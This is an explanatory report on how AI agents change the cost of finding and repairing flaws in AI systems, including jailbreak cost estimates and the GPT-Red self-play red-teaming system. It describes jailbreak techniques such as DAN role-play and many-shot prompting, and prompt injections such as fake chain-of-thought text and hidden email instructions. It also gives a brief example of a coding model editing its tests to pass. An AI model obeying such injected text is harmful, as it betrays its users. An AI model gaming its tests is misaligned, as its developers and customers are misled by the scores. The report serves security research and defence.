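# How AI agents change the economics of finding and fixing flaws in AI systems

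## The kinds of flaw in AI systems and the path from discovery to repair

A flaw in an AI system is any weakness that lets the system do something its developer meant to prevent. Some flaws are in the trained model and others are in the ordinary software around it. Until recently, people found flaws mostly by hand, and few people were good at it. AI agents, which are language models that run programs and work through many steps on their own, can now do much of this searching at a small fraction of the price. Both attackers and developers can use them. Whether this helps one side more than the other depends largely on what happens after someone finds a flaw, and on who pays for each step.

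*FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), a design for a common reporting form, defines a flaw as conditions or behaviours that allow the violation of a written or unwritten policy on an AI system's safety, security or unwanted effects. It distinguishes a flaw from an incident, which is a real event that has already done harm or broken a policy. The definition has to be broad because the four kinds of flaw that matter here have little in common technically.

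### Four kinds of flaw

The most familiar flaw is the jailbreak, an input that gets a model to comply with a request its safeguards should refuse. For example, a user asks a chatbot how to make a poison, gets a refusal, and then asks it to play a character who has no rules. IBM's *What is a prompt injection attack?* describes a well-known version in which the model plays "DAN", an AI with no restrictions, and notes that people often share working prompts online. The user wants the jailbreak to succeed, so the victim is someone else, in this case whoever the poison is for. The developer can retrain the model or filter its inputs and outputs. If the model is open-weight, meaning anyone can download its parameters, the developer can't update copies that people have already downloaded.

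With prompt injection, the user is usually the victim. An outsider hides instructions in something the AI system reads, such as a web page, and the system follows them instead of doing the user's task. OpenAI's *Understanding prompt injections* (2025) compares this to phishing. OpenAI gives the example of a malicious email that tries to get the agent in its Atlas browser to forward tax documents to the attacker. The user might have asked only for a summary of the inbox. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) says prompt injection is hard to prevent because language models have no built-in separation between instructions and data. The usual defences try to add one on top. The model's developer can train it to resist, while the company that built the email assistant can take the blunter step of making it ask before sending mail.

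A reward hack is a way for a model to score well in training or testing without doing the intended task, and it requires no attacker. Suppose a developer rewards a coding model whenever its program passes a set of tests, and the model learns to edit the tests. The developer is harmed first, because it has paid to train a bad habit and believes the scores. The customer is harmed later, when the program doesn't work. The developer can fix the flaw because it wrote the tests and the scoring rule.

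AI-stack software flaws are ordinary vulnerabilities in the programs that train, serve or connect AI models. One such program, LiteLLM, is a gateway that passes an application's requests to different model providers. A break-in can expose the messages and access keys that go through it. eSecurity Planet's *CISA Adds 7 Exploited Flaws as Attackers Target AI Infrastructure* (2026) reported in September that a LiteLLM flaw was among seven that the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) had listed as under active attack. The damage falls on the organisation running the software and on its customers. The program's maintainers write the patch, and every organisation that runs the program then has to install it.

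### Flaws that need the model to act

Prompt injections and software flaws overlap. Many programs act on what a model writes, so a hidden instruction can travel through the model into the code behind it. *Towards Demystifying and Repairing LLM-in-the-Loop Vulnerabilities* (Ma, Rong and colleagues, 2026) calls a flaw an LLM-in-the-loop vulnerability if the attack needs the large language model (LLM) to act, and an LLM-ecosystem vulnerability if it doesn't.

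Their examples make the distinction fairly clear. In Langroid, a toolkit for building agents, an attacker could induce the agent to put a malicious expression into a query, and the program then evaluated that expression as code. The attack depended on what the model wrote. In Hugging Face's Transformers library, a malicious model file could run an attacker's code as soon as someone loaded it, without the model generating any text. The underlying mistake, trusting a file from an unknown source, is much older than language models.

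A model can take part in an attack by writing code or a database query that a program then runs. It can also choose a tool, or fill in the tool's settings, in a way that helps the attacker. The program may also display or parse the model's output as if it were safe.

Ma and colleagues gathered 2,888 vulnerability records for 230 open-source AI components, and five researchers reviewed them by hand. They found 41 flaws that needed the model to act, 75 ordinary flaws in software built around a model, and 2,772 that they judged unrelated to language models. The count of 41 is probably a little low because they left out doubtful cases, but an earlier dataset they cite also contains few such flaws, 11 out of 1,229. The 41 were unusually serious, with 51.2% rated "critical", the highest level. It is unclear how much higher that share is than for the ordinary flaws, because the paper's abstract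 gives the gap as 15.5 points and its body gives 28.8.

Most recorded flaws in AI software look like flaws in any other software, but most jailbreaks don't appear in those records.

### CVE records and the known-exploited list

The main public record is the CVE (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures) catalogue, which gives each known software vulnerability a unique identifier. CISA sponsors it and the non-profit MITRE Corporation runs it. Software companies, open-source projects, coordination centres, bounty firms and research groups can all become authorised to issue identifiers for an agreed range of products. An issuer typically reserves an identifier when it accepts a report, then publishes the record when the flaw becomes public, usually together with a fix. Mosk (2026), in *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?*, notes that a researcher whose report the vendor ignores can go to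 an independent issuer and publish anyway.

CISA keeps a list of flaws known to have been exploited, which a CVE record alone doesn't show. CISA's *Reducing the Significant Risk of Known Exploited Vulnerabilities* sets three conditions for entry: the flaw has a CVE identifier, reliable evidence shows real attacks, and defenders have a clear action they can take. A failed attack counts, even against a decoy machine, but scanning for the flaw or publishing demonstration code does not.

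CISA's list is about 0.4% the size of the CVE catalogue. Bonhomme and Dulaunoy (2026), in *Exploited Before It Was Fixed?*, counted 418,263 CVE records on 3 November 2026 and 1,766 entries on CISA's list. That ratio is somewhat low because the list only opened in November 2021. Mosk, who also used a larger commercial catalogue, still finds that attackers exploited only about 1% of recent vulnerabilities within two or three months of publication. CISA therefore uses the list to decide what to fix first. Under a directive that CISA (2026) issued in June, US federal agencies must consider whether a flaw is on the list, how exposed the machine is, whether attackers can automate the attack, and how much damage a successful attack does.

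AI flaws fit these institutions badly. OpenAI (2025) assigns CVE identifiers to vulnerabilities in software it distributes, but generally not to problems on its own servers, and its policy excludes jailbreaks. NVIDIA argues that identifiers belong to applications and frameworks, and that a model's susceptibility to hostile inputs is a statistical property that application designers have to allow for. Minutes of the CVE Board describe a draft playbook on when AI flaws, including prompt injection, should get identifiers. CISA requires an identifier for its known-exploited list, so a jailbreak without one would not appear there even if people used it every day for a year, and its absence from the list is not evidence of safety.

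### From introduction to attack

Seven things can happen to a flaw: someone introduces it, finds it, validates it, reports it, repairs it, deploys the repair, and exploits it. The first six tend to happen in that order, but exploitation does not tend to come last.

New abilities often bring new flaws. The developer of a hypothetical email assistant introduces a flaw on the day the assistant gains permission to send mail, because instructions hidden in a message can then do real damage. *Defensive Sufficiency in a Stackelberg Model of AI Security* (Majumdar and Chavan, 2026) describes one such case, many-shot jailbreaking, which fills a long prompt with examples of bad behaviour and became possible once models could read prompts that long.

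Months later a researcher sends the assistant a message with hidden text, and the assistant forwards a file. At this point the researcher has only a candidate finding. Validating it means showing that the problem is real and that someone else can reproduce it. In ordinary software that can be quick, since a program that crashes on a certain input will often crash on it again. Models answer partly at random, so one success might mean the attack works half the time or once in five hundred tries. Majumdar and Chavan suggest counting a randomised system as protected when the chance of the harmful outcome falls below a chosen threshold. That is sensible, but validation then requires many attempts and an argument about the threshold.

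The researcher then reports the flaw. In software, the finder usually gives the vendor a fixed period, often 90 days, before making details public. Practice varies more among AI developers. *Measuring the Vulnerability Disclosure Policies of AI Vendors* (2025) found that 36% offered no channel for reports, and that prompt injection was in scope in 71% of cases but jailbreaking in only 27%. Longpre and colleagues add that recipients don't pass reports on by default. If the hidden text works on four companies' assistants, the researcher has to write to all four.

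The developer can then repair the flaw by filtering messages, retraining the model, or revoking the permission. Blocking only the original message may leave paraphrases of it working, which is a major reason repairing a model differs from patching software.

A repair also has to reach the systems in use. If the assistant runs on the developer's servers, one update covers everybody, but many customers who run it themselves will be slow to install it. CyberScoop quotes CISA officials citing a Verizon finding that in 2025 organisations fully fixed only 26% of the vulnerabilities on the list of those known to be exploited by attackers, down from 38% the year before.

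Attackers can exploit a flaw at any point after its discovery, including immediately if they discovered it themselves. Security people call a flaw a zero-day when attacks begin before a fix or a public warning exists. Bonhomme and Dulaunoy looked at 3,758 vulnerabilities with evidence of exploitation and, after setting aside entries that catalogues had added in bulk, could establish the order of attack and patch for 366. Evidence of a patch came first in 307 cases, and evidence of an attack came first in 59. Both orders clearly occur, but the split is rough because both dates can lag behind the real events.

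Defenders can also trigger an attack by reporting or patching a flaw. *Vulnerability Identification by Harnessing Inter-connected Multi-Source Information* (2026) cites work by Pan and colleagues on issue reports (notes telling a project about a bug) that were linked to CVE records. Of these reports, 98.7% predated the official disclosure, and 39.9% contained the steps of the attack. A patch also shows a careful reader what was wrong, and CISA expects AI to shorten the time between a patch and the first attack on those who haven't installed it.

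### What a finding costs

For decades the pace of this work depended on a small number of experts. Mosk counts about 7,200 outside people and teams credited with at least one vulnerability in 2024, for all the software in the catalogue, and describes work that took a skilled researcher weeks. Fuzzers, automated tools that feed a program mutated inputs until it crashes, made some bugs easy to find long before language models. But as Pesoli, Errico and Cavallaro (2026) point out in *Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics?*, a crash is not yet an attack, and turning one into a dependable attack remained specialist work. They cite a broker that in 2024 reportedly offered $5 million to $7 million for iPhone zero-days, a price for exclusive, working attacks rather than bug reports.

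Two kinds of cost matter here. A fixed cost is one the searcher pays once, however many flaws turn up, such as learning an unfamiliar codebase or building a rig to run tests. The marginal cost is the cost of one more attempt. Agents lower both, and they make the marginal cost of a *candidate* very small. The cost of a *validated finding* is another matter. Pesoli and colleagues define it as

cost per validated finding = (G + V) / (N × p)

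where G is the total cost of generating candidates, V the cost of checking them, N the number of candidates and p the share that turn out to be genuine.

An example with invented but plausible numbers shows what determines the cost of a validated finding. At the prices Pesoli and colleagues quote for the model Claude Opus 4.6, a run that reads a million tokens (fragments of words) and writes 40,000 costs $6. Suppose 100 runs yield 100 candidates, for $600. An engineer at $100 an hour spends two hours checking each, for $20,000, and one in five is real. Each validated finding then costs $1,030. If the model were ten times cheaper, that figure would fall only to $1,003. If instead only one candidate in twenty were real, it would rise to $4,120. Once candidates are cheap, the cost of a validated finding is almost entirely the cost of checking one candidate divided by the share of candidates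 that are real. A search that produces cheaper candidates can therefore make validated findings more expensive if a smaller share of those candidates is real.

Pesoli and colleagues also count among a defender's costs the hours spent preparing a fix and the hours the maintainer spends reviewing and shipping it. An attacker skips those hours and needs only one flaw that works, though making it reliable against a defended target still takes work. Attackers also have other ways in. In the 2025 Verizon figures that Pesoli and colleagues cite, 20% of breaches began with exploited vulnerabilities and 22% with abused credentials, so attacks need not rise in proportion as flaws become cheaper to find.

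People who handle vulnerabilities for a living already partly disagree about which stage becomes the bottleneck, and for whom, if discovery becomes cheap for everyone. At a forum that the CVE Program (2026) held in July, Deana O'Meara of NVIDIA said the hard part was moving from finding flaws to validating, coordinating and fixing them at scale. Speakers for open-source projects described maintainers with little money or staff sorting through duplicates and false positives. By contrast, Chris Nims of Capital One, a bank that can release new software continuously, said that about 80% of the AI-written fixes under discussion needed no changes from a human reviewer, and that engineers could spend longer arguing over whether a flaw was exploitable than it would take to fix it.

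## What it costs an attacker to find a working jailbreak

The simplest estimate of a jailbreak's cost is the average spending per attempt divided by the attack success rate, the share of attempts that achieve the attacker's goal. An attacker who spends 50 cents per attempt and succeeds one time in twenty pays $10 per success on average. Dividing the cost per success with a defence by the cost without it gives a rough measure of how effective the defence is.

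*TRACE* (Miah, Anika and colleagues, 2026) tested a defence that trains a model to reason about where a conversation is heading before it replies. The tests used a small open-weight model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, and seven automated attacks that work over several messages, each with the same 120 harmful requests. The defence cut the average success rate from 74.9% to 14.5% and multiplied the cost per successful jailbreak by between 3.1 and 122, depending on the attack.

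The ratio of 122 is fragile because it rests on only two successes. That attack succeeded on 86.7% of the requests without the defence and on 1.7% with it, which is two requests out of 120. One more success would have cut the ratio to about 80. Ratios based on very few successes are always this unstable, which is a problem because a good defence leaves few successes.

The ratio also means little without a measure of how helpful the model remains, since a model that refused everything would make jailbreaks infinitely expensive. STAIR, another defence that relies on reasoning, made one of the attacks 8.1 times as costly, compared with 5.2 times for TRACE. But with STAIR the model fully answered only 44.1% of a set of harmless prompts that sound dangerous, compared with 93.0% with TRACE and 93.2% with no defence. By contrast, a filter called Llama Guard left the cost of two of the seven attacks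 unchanged.

Miah and colleagues count effort in messages, attempts or rounds of search, depending on the attack, so their ratios don't convert into dollars. More fundamentally, cost per success covers only one answer to one request, and someone trying to build a weapon or break into a network probably has dozens of questions. If one jailbreak works on nearly all of them, the attacker has to search only once.

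### The price of a reusable jailbreak

A universal jailbreak is a reusable jailbreak that works on most harmful requests in a domain, such as chemistry or hacking. FAR.AI, a research nonprofit in Berkeley, California, has tried to estimate the dollar cost of finding one. In *AI Security Leaderboard*, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) count a jailbreak as universal if it works on at least 75% of the test requests in one domain.

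The cost estimate assumes an attacker with a large pool of candidate jailbreaks and a limited budget. The attacker picks a candidate at random and tries it on eight requests. If it works on fewer than four, the attacker discards it and picks another. Otherwise, the attacker continues to 103 requests, and stops at the first candidate whose success rate exceeds 75%.

The long test is needed because eight requests give only a rough estimate of how often a candidate works. A candidate that works on six of eight might work half the time or nearly always. The figure of 103 comes from a standard sample-size calculation. With 103 requests, a candidate whose true rate is exactly 75% has at most a 5% chance of passing the test for beating the 75% bar, and one whose true rate is 85% has at least an 80% chance of passing. An attacker who wanted to tell 75% from 80% would need 441 requests.

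The expected cost of finding one universal jailbreak is then

cost = c × [8 + s × (103 − 8)] × (V / W) × R

The price of one attempt, c, depends on how much text the model reads and writes and on what its developer charges. The term in square brackets is the average number of attempts per candidate. Every candidate gets eight attempts, and the share s that survives screening gets 95 more. V is the number of candidates in the pool, and W is the number that should pass both tests, so V / W is the number of candidates the attacker works through for each success. R corrects for near-duplicates.

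Timm and colleagues estimate W by multiplying each candidate's chance of surviving the screen by its chance of passing the long test, then adding up the results. They also mark down doubtful candidates before the long test. A candidate that worked on half the requests or fewer contributes nothing, and one that worked on at least 90% counts as fully reliable, with a sliding scale in between. Changing the shape of that scale hardly affects the cost.

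R corrects for near-duplicates among the successful candidates. Suppose ten candidates work equally well. R is 1 if they have nothing in common. If they are all the same idea presented differently, R is 10 and the formula treats them as one success. Between these extremes, R depends on how many components each pair shares. For example, if every pair overlapped by about 11%, R would be 2.

In an example with invented numbers, each attempt costs $0.02 and a tenth of candidates survive screening. The average candidate then takes 8 + 0.1 × 95 = 17.5 attempts, or $0.35. With one confirmed success per 50 candidates, the search costs $17.50, and an R of 2 doubles that to $35. An attacker who skipped the screen and ran all 103 attempts on every candidate would pay about $200 for the same result.

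Whether R belongs in the formula is debatable. An attacker who draws at random from this exact pool and needs only one success benefits as much from ten near-duplicates as from ten different ideas, because the chance of drawing one that works is the same. For that attacker, including R overstates the cost. Including it makes more sense for an attacker with a slightly different toolkit, which might lack the one idea that all ten near-duplicates depend on. No real attacker has exactly FAR.AI's pool, so some correction seems reasonable, though its size is a judgement call.

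### What FAR.AI found

Timm and colleagues built their candidate jailbreaks from 67 components, most of them adapted from published papers, code repositories and online forums. These can be combined in more than 100 million ways. The toolkit drew 1,000 combinations at random, and one experienced red-teamer, a person who attacks systems with permission, specified another 500 by hand. The researchers tested all 1,500 on the main models of four developers in June and July 2026.

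The test set held 360 harmful requests, 72 in each of five domains: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosives, and cyber. Half were technical requests reviewed by outside experts, and half were blunter requests with obvious bad intent. The 103-request test belongs to the cost estimate, not to this experiment. Testing every candidate jailbreak on every request would have cost too much, so the researchers screened candidates in stages. A candidate had to work on at least half of 8 requests in a domain, then half of another 24, and finally three quarters of all 72. An answer counted only if three automated graders agreed that it was compliant, relevant and detailed enough.

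| Model | Universal jailbreaks from 1,000 random candidates | Average spending per universal jailbreak | Formula estimate by domain | Universal jailbreaks from 500 expert candidates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | $58 | $102 to $206; biology above $14,200 | 385 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | $278 | $307 to $581; biology above $14,200 | 231 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | none found | above $14,200 in all five | 0 |
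| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | none found | above $14,200 in all five | 0 |

The $58 and $278 are averages, calculated by dividing total spending by the number of jailbreaks found. They imply that the whole random search cost about $3,700 on Grok 4.5 and $5,000 on Gemini 3.1 Pro. Gemini's average is based on only 18 successes, so sampling error alone means the true average could be anywhere from roughly $180 to $440.

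The formula gives higher figures for both models, and it can also change which domain looks weakest. FAR.AI's announcement, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), puts the average cost for Grok 4.5 at $24 in cyber, its cheapest domain. The formula puts cyber at $206, making it the most expensive of the four domains in which Grok 4.5 failed. Many of the cyber jailbreaks were probably variations on a few ideas or barely qualified as jailbreaks, and the formula gives less credit for both. An attacker with FAR.AI's toolkit should expect to pay closer to $24, while someone building their own should probably expect to pay more than $206.

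The dollar amounts also depend on how long a screen the attacker uses. When Timm and colleagues recalculated the cost with screens of different lengths, the median across domains for Grok 4.5 ranged from $122 with a three-request screen to $925 with no screen. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, it ranged from $285 to about $3,300. Grok 4.5 was the cheapest to break at every setting and Gemini 3.1 Pro the next cheapest, so the ranking is much more robust than any individual price.

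### Why $14,200 is not a price

If no candidate works, W is close to zero and the formula gives an infinite cost, so Timm and colleagues replace W with the largest value that fits the evidence. If three in every 1,000 candidates were universal jailbreaks, a search of 1,000 would find none only about 5% of the time. Finding none in 1,000 therefore gives 95% confidence that the true share is below three in 1,000. If the share were exactly three in 1,000, the formula would give a search cost of $14,200.

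The $14,200 figure for Claude Fable 5 is a lower bound on the cost of finding a jailbreak with this kind of search, so an attacker who spends that much can't expect to find one. The real cost could be ten times higher, or the pool may contain no working jailbreak. The bound also depends heavily on how many candidates FAR.AI tested. If it had tested ten times as many and still found nothing, the bound would have risen about tenfold without any change in the model. Biology on Grok 4.5 has the same $14,200 bound, even though that model is easy to jailbreak in other domains, so the figure can't be used to rank the models or domains that share it.

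This bound is also not a minimum cost for every attacker, because it covers only random draws from this pool, and a better method could cost less. FAR.AI's headline that costs vary "over a hundredfold" compares the $58 average with this bound. Using only the formula's figures, the cost gap between Grok 4.5 and the two strongest models, all on sale in the same month, is still at least 70-fold in cyber and nearly 140-fold in chemistry.

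### What expertise adds

On Grok 4.5, 6.3% of the random candidates and 77% of the expert's candidates were universal jailbreaks. On Gemini 3.1 Pro, the shares were 1.8% and 46%. So one person's judgement raised the success rate about 12-fold on Grok and about 26-fold on Gemini, with no candidate tuned to a particular model.

The dollar figures leave out this person's time, which probably adds little to the cost. If the 500 candidates took a 40-hour week at $100 an hour, the labour would add about $10 to the cost of each of the 385 jailbreaks of Grok 4.5. Expertise of this sort is a fixed cost, so the cost per jailbreak falls quickly as more of the candidates work.

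The expert found nothing on Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol either. On the two weaker models, the success rates of random and expert candidates were closely correlated across domains (rank correlation 0.93). Timm and colleagues conclude that the expert was exploiting the same weak points more efficiently rather than finding new ones. If so, cheap random search is a decent guide to where a skilled attacker would succeed, at least with attacks of this type.

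### Where the estimates could be wrong

The largest omission from FAR.AI's leaderboard is adaptive attacks, in which the attacker watches how the model responds and adjusts. FAR.AI left them out because each requires its own expensive search against the live model. In *Is Offense or Defense Dominant?*, a Cognitive Revolution interview, FAR.AI's Adam Gleave says the test is deliberately not the hardest possible. The omission matters little for Grok 4.5, which fails anyway, but a great deal for the two models that held, since Timm and colleagues say adaptive methods can be particularly effective where fixed attacks stop making progress. The leaderboard doesn't show what an adaptive attacker would pay to break Claude Fable 5, which is the more interesting number.

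The UK AI Security Institute measures how much expert time it takes to jailbreak a model, which provides some evidence on skilled, adaptive attackers. In *State of Jailbreaks*, an undated talk, Davies reports that the time needed to jailbreak some models rose from 10 minutes to 7 hours over six months. At $100 an hour, the cost rose from about $17 to $700. The institute's experts still broke every system they tested. Davies credits the gains to engineering investment and found almost no relationship between how capable a model is and how well it resists jailbreaks, so a developer can't count on a more capable model being more expensive to break.

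FAR.AI's graders are another source of error. When people checked 600 answers by hand, they found that the graders had counted only 2.3% of the failures as jailbreaks but had missed 23.6% of the real jailbreaks. FAR.AI argues that this doesn't change the comparison between models, and that seems right for the overall ranking. But at the average miss rate, a jailbreak that worked on 95% of requests would score about 73% and fall short of the 75% threshold.

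In biology, the graders missed a third of the real jailbreaks, so a jailbreak that worked every time would score about 67% on average. The fact that no biology jailbreak reached the required score on Grok 4.5 or Gemini 3.1 Pro is therefore weak evidence that their biology safeguards are good. Some biology jailbreaks did reach it on the older Grok 4.3, so the miss rate must vary between jailbreaks. The hand-checked sample contained no real jailbreaks of Anthropic's or OpenAI's models, so the graders' miss rate for those models is unknown.

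The estimates are too low for an ordinary criminal for other reasons too. They assume the attacker already has FAR.AI's toolkit, so they leave out the cost of building it, and they ignore the risk of getting caught. In the invented example above, $35 pays for 1,750 attempts. In practice, each attempt would be a request for help with something like nerve agents, sent from an account that the developer can watch and close. FAR.AI says the figures measure how hard an attack is to find and are not a market price.

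FAR.AI says it will add models to the leaderboard as developers release them. It has also separately tested a newer open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro. In November, Struppek, Ceballo and Pelrine (2026) reported in *A few lines of text bypass Kimi K3.1 Pro's safeguards* that the model complied with 0.3% of harmful requests when asked directly, and with up to 99.4% under a single reusable attack. They give a success rate but no search cost, so the result can't be added to the table. Still, once a search has produced a short reusable text, later users can apply it at almost no cost.

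### Paying for the search once

An attacker who reuses a jailbreak can amortise the fixed cost of finding it over every request and every model on which it works.

*AUTORISE* (Gautam, Bahramali and Atluri, 2026) gives the clearest figures for a search that an AI agent runs by itself. Its coding agent edits a program that generates attacks, runs it for five minutes, reads the results, and keeps the edit if the score improves. One search targeted four moderately protected models, and a second targeted two better protected ones, GPT-5.4 and o4-mini. Together, the two searches cost $115.85 and took about 15 hours, with no human labelling.

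The run on the easier models produced 579 successful jailbreak prompts for $41.07, or 7 cents each. The harder run produced 258 for $74.78, or 29 cents each. Much of that money was spent during a long early stretch when only 1% to 2% of attempts worked. In both runs, more than half the spending paid for other models to judge whether attempts had succeeded. As with software flaws, checking attempts is the main expense because generating them is so cheap.

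None of these figures are comparable with FAR.AI's $58, which is for a universal jailbreak that has to work on three quarters of a domain. A 7-cent success is one prompt that got one harmful answer.

Gautam and colleagues then kept the 200 best prompts from each run and tried them on five models that the agent had never attacked. The prompts from the easier run succeeded 40.0% of the time on average and those from the harder run 35.7%, compared with 23.0% for the best existing collection. Testing each additional model cost between $1 and $3. If the typical cost is $2, an attacker who uses the prompts on one model pays a total of $118. The cost per model falls to about $14 over ten models and about $3 over a hundred.

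Success rates varied widely between target models. Prompts from the easier run worked 88% of the time on GPT-4.1-mini, a close relative of two of the models the agent had practised on, but only 21% of the time on Grok 4. Prompts from the harder run worked more consistently, succeeding 40.5% to 44.5% of the time on three models from other companies. Spending more on a difficult search seems to have produced prompts that transfer better between models. On GPT-5.2, however, the two sets worked only 3.0% and 8.5% of the time, so a strong safeguard can still leave an attacker with little to show for the spending.

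Reuse is also less reliable than the totals suggest. When the researchers sent the same prompts again, only about 29% of those that had worked on GPT-5.4 worked again, and about 43% on o4-mini. An attacker who resends a prompt a few times will often get through, but the extra attempts add cost and make the attacker easier to spot.

To test how much of this is due to the agent, Gautam and colleagues ran the search three times on GPT-4.1 with different amounts of freedom. In the later rounds, the success rate averaged 46% when the agent could only adjust numerical settings, 64% when it could also add new prompt templates, and 79% when it could rewrite the whole program. They tested only one fairly weak model, so the size of the gap may not carry over to others. Still, the gains came from the kind of redesign that previously took a human researcher, and the agent did it for a few dollars per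 hour.

Attackers can sometimes avoid the cost of finding a jailbreak by reusing one that someone else found for an earlier model. FAR.AI's *Security Stress Test* (2026) found that a public jailbreak for DeepSeek-V4-Pro's predecessor worked on the new model without modification. Across the domains it tested, low-skill attackers succeeded 98% to 100% of the time.

Working prompt injections are similarly cheap to find. *AutoRedClaw* (Li, Hu and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that writes attacks on personal-assistant agents, along with the fake files and web pages needed to test them. It produced working cases for less than $0.10 each, and more than 30% of its attempts were effective. The researchers used 330 of the cases as a fixed test of seven agent programs with four leading models. Most combinations failed on more than half the cases. Those that did better lost a good deal of usefulness,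 much as STAIR did.

### Whether the answers are worth having

A jailbreak is worth less if the answers it produces are bad. In 2025 Nikolić, Sun and colleagues used the term "jailbreak tax" for the drop in a model's performance that a jailbreak can cause. If only half the answers are correct, each correct one costs the attacker twice as much, and the attacker still has to work out which half. An expert may be able to do that, but a novice, who has the most to gain from the model's help, usually can't. A large tax would therefore protect best against the least skilled attackers.

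More recent evidence suggests that the jailbreak tax has mostly disappeared for the strongest models. *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, May 2026) found minimal loss under sophisticated jailbreaks, according to PulseAugur, a site that summarises AI research. Timm and colleagues cite the same paper for the view that the tax disappears as models become more capable, and they advise against relying on the tax for safety. This is compatible with the earlier finding, because a weak model may lose track of the question while it deals with a complicated prompt, whereas a strong one has enough ability to handle both.

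FAR.AI did not measure the tax. Its graders checked whether answers were specific and relevant, not whether they were correct, so the $58 for Grok 4.5 buys detailed answers that might contain mistakes. If Zhu and colleagues are right, those mistakes will be about as common as in the model's ordinary answers.

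## What developers gain by attacking their own models

A developer can run the same kind of search on its own model before release, then train the model to resist whatever works. Until recently, weak attacks limited this approach. OpenAI has said that automated red teams, in which a model proposes and improves the attacks, often repeated known tricks or invented new ones that didn't work. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes a better attacker that the company trained with reinforcement learning, which makes a model more likely to repeat behaviour that earns a reward.

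In July 2026 OpenAI announced a much larger version, GPT-Red. It mostly looks for prompt injections, a term OpenAI uses more broadly than usual to cover both indirect and direct injections. Indirect injections are the hidden instructions described earlier. In a direct injection, the user types hostile instructions to try to override rules set by the company that runs the service.

### How GPT-Red learns to attack

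*GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026) describes training by self-play, in which an attacker model and several defender models improve by competing with each other. The attacker started as a copy of GPT-5.5, OpenAI's best model at the time.

Each round begins with an ordinary task for one of the defenders, such as searching a company's files to answer a question. The training program picks a spot where an outsider could plausibly interfere, usually the result of a single tool call, and gives the attacker a goal, such as getting the defender to send an access key to an outside address. The attacker drafts a hostile text and tries it on the defender. It sees the defender's response and often the probability the defender assigned to each fragment of it. The attacker can revise the text and try again, up to a limit, before submitting a final version. The program then discards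 the practice runs and inserts the final text, and the defender continues the task.

The attacker earns a reward if its final attack achieves the goal within the rules. An attack earns nothing if it changes something a real outsider couldn't. The defender earns its reward by resisting the attack and completing the user's task, so it gains little by refusing every task. Reinforcement learning then updates both models.

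The attacks get harder to resist because once the defenders have learned to ignore a trick, the attacker is no longer rewarded for it and has to find another. Early in training, GPT-Red wrote crude commands to ignore previous instructions. Later it found what OpenAI calls the fake chain-of-thought attack. Many models write out their reasoning before they act, and GPT-Red learned to plant search results that imitate this reasoning, including an invented policy and a command to run. The defender then treated the planted text as its own reasoning and ran the command.

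Having several defenders also matters. When Wallace and colleagues trained the attacker against only one defender, it often settled on a narrow class of attacks. In a test with nine defenders, attacks that beat one model didn't always beat the others, which suggests the attacker had learned to look for each model's weaknesses.

OpenAI then used GPT-Red to write injections for training its next production model, GPT-5.6, and mixed them with the usual training tasks. For one group of attacks, OpenAI trained GPT-5.6 on the half that succeeded least often and kept the stronger half for testing. Weaker versions of GPT-Red had already contributed to several earlier models, so comparisons between GPT-5.6 and its recent predecessors show the effect of using a stronger attacker rather than of using one at all.

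### GPT-Red compared with human red-teamers

The main comparison comes from a replica of a public contest run by the security company Gray Swan and several partners. Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026) report that in the original contest, 464 people made 272,000 attempts to inject instructions into 13 models over three weeks, for $40,000 in prizes. That is about 15 cents of prize money per attempt, not counting the contestants' time. Between 0.5% and 8.5% of attempts succeeded, depending on the model.

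OpenAI rebuilt the contest's scenarios, none of which GPT-Red had trained on, and used GPT-5.1 as the target. GPT-Red succeeded in 84% of the scenarios, compared with 13% for the human red-teamers, according to OpenAI's *GPT‑Red* (2026).

Some of that 71-point gap comes from access to the target. Wallace and colleagues also tested GPT-5.5 without special training as an attacker. It roughly matched the humans when it had to write a single attack without testing it, and did much better when it could try drafts on the target. GPT-Red did better still, so its training clearly also contributed to the gap. People in a public contest can try again too, but they wouldn't normally see a target's internal probabilities.

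The contest also fixed the scenarios in advance. Wallace and colleagues say the result doesn't make GPT-Red universally better than people, because people might think of a scenario or a class of attack that it doesn't try. For now, people and GPT-Red find more of the same attacks than one might expect. Academic researchers independently discovered the fake chain-of-thought attack at about the same time as GPT-Red.

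Two smaller tests are closer to real use. In one, GPT-Red practised on a simulation of an AI agent that runs a vending machine in OpenAI's office, then attacked the live agent. An outsider would have had to build the simulation first. By posing as a trusted administrator, GPT-Red got the agent to cut the price of an expensive item to $0.50. It also got the agent to order a new item worth over $100 and offer it for $0.50, and to cancel another customer's order. In the other test, GPT-Red and plain GPT-5.5 each tried to steal data from a coding agent in ten scenarios. They made similar progress on the easy scenarios, but GPT-Red continued to make progress after GPT-5.5 stopped.

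### How much tougher GPT-5.6 became

OpenAI reports that its models have become much better at resisting direct injections. Fake chain-of-thought attacks succeeded more than 95% of the time against GPT-5.1 but less than 10% against GPT-5.6 Sol, the largest of the three GPT-5.6 models. On OpenAI's hardest direct-injection test, Sol failed one sixth as often as the company's best model from four months earlier. Only 0.05% of GPT-Red's direct injections worked on Sol.

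These results measure different things. The first result is about one class of attack, which OpenAI knew about and trained against. OpenAI's announcement doesn't give the failure rates behind the sixfold improvement, which could be a fall from 60% to 10% or from 0.6% to 0.1%. The 0.05% figure measures resistance to the attacker that helped train the model.

GPT-5.6 did worse against attacks and in settings that OpenAI kept out of training, including the stronger half of GPT-Red's attacks and all of agentic coding, where a model edits files and runs programs. It resisted between just over 50% and 89% of the attacks in these groups. The failure rates are far above 0.05%, but they are a poor measure of everyday risk because OpenAI chose some of the attacks for their strength. GPT-5.6 did resist every human-written attack in the 2025 contest dataset, once OpenAI had corrected one grading error.

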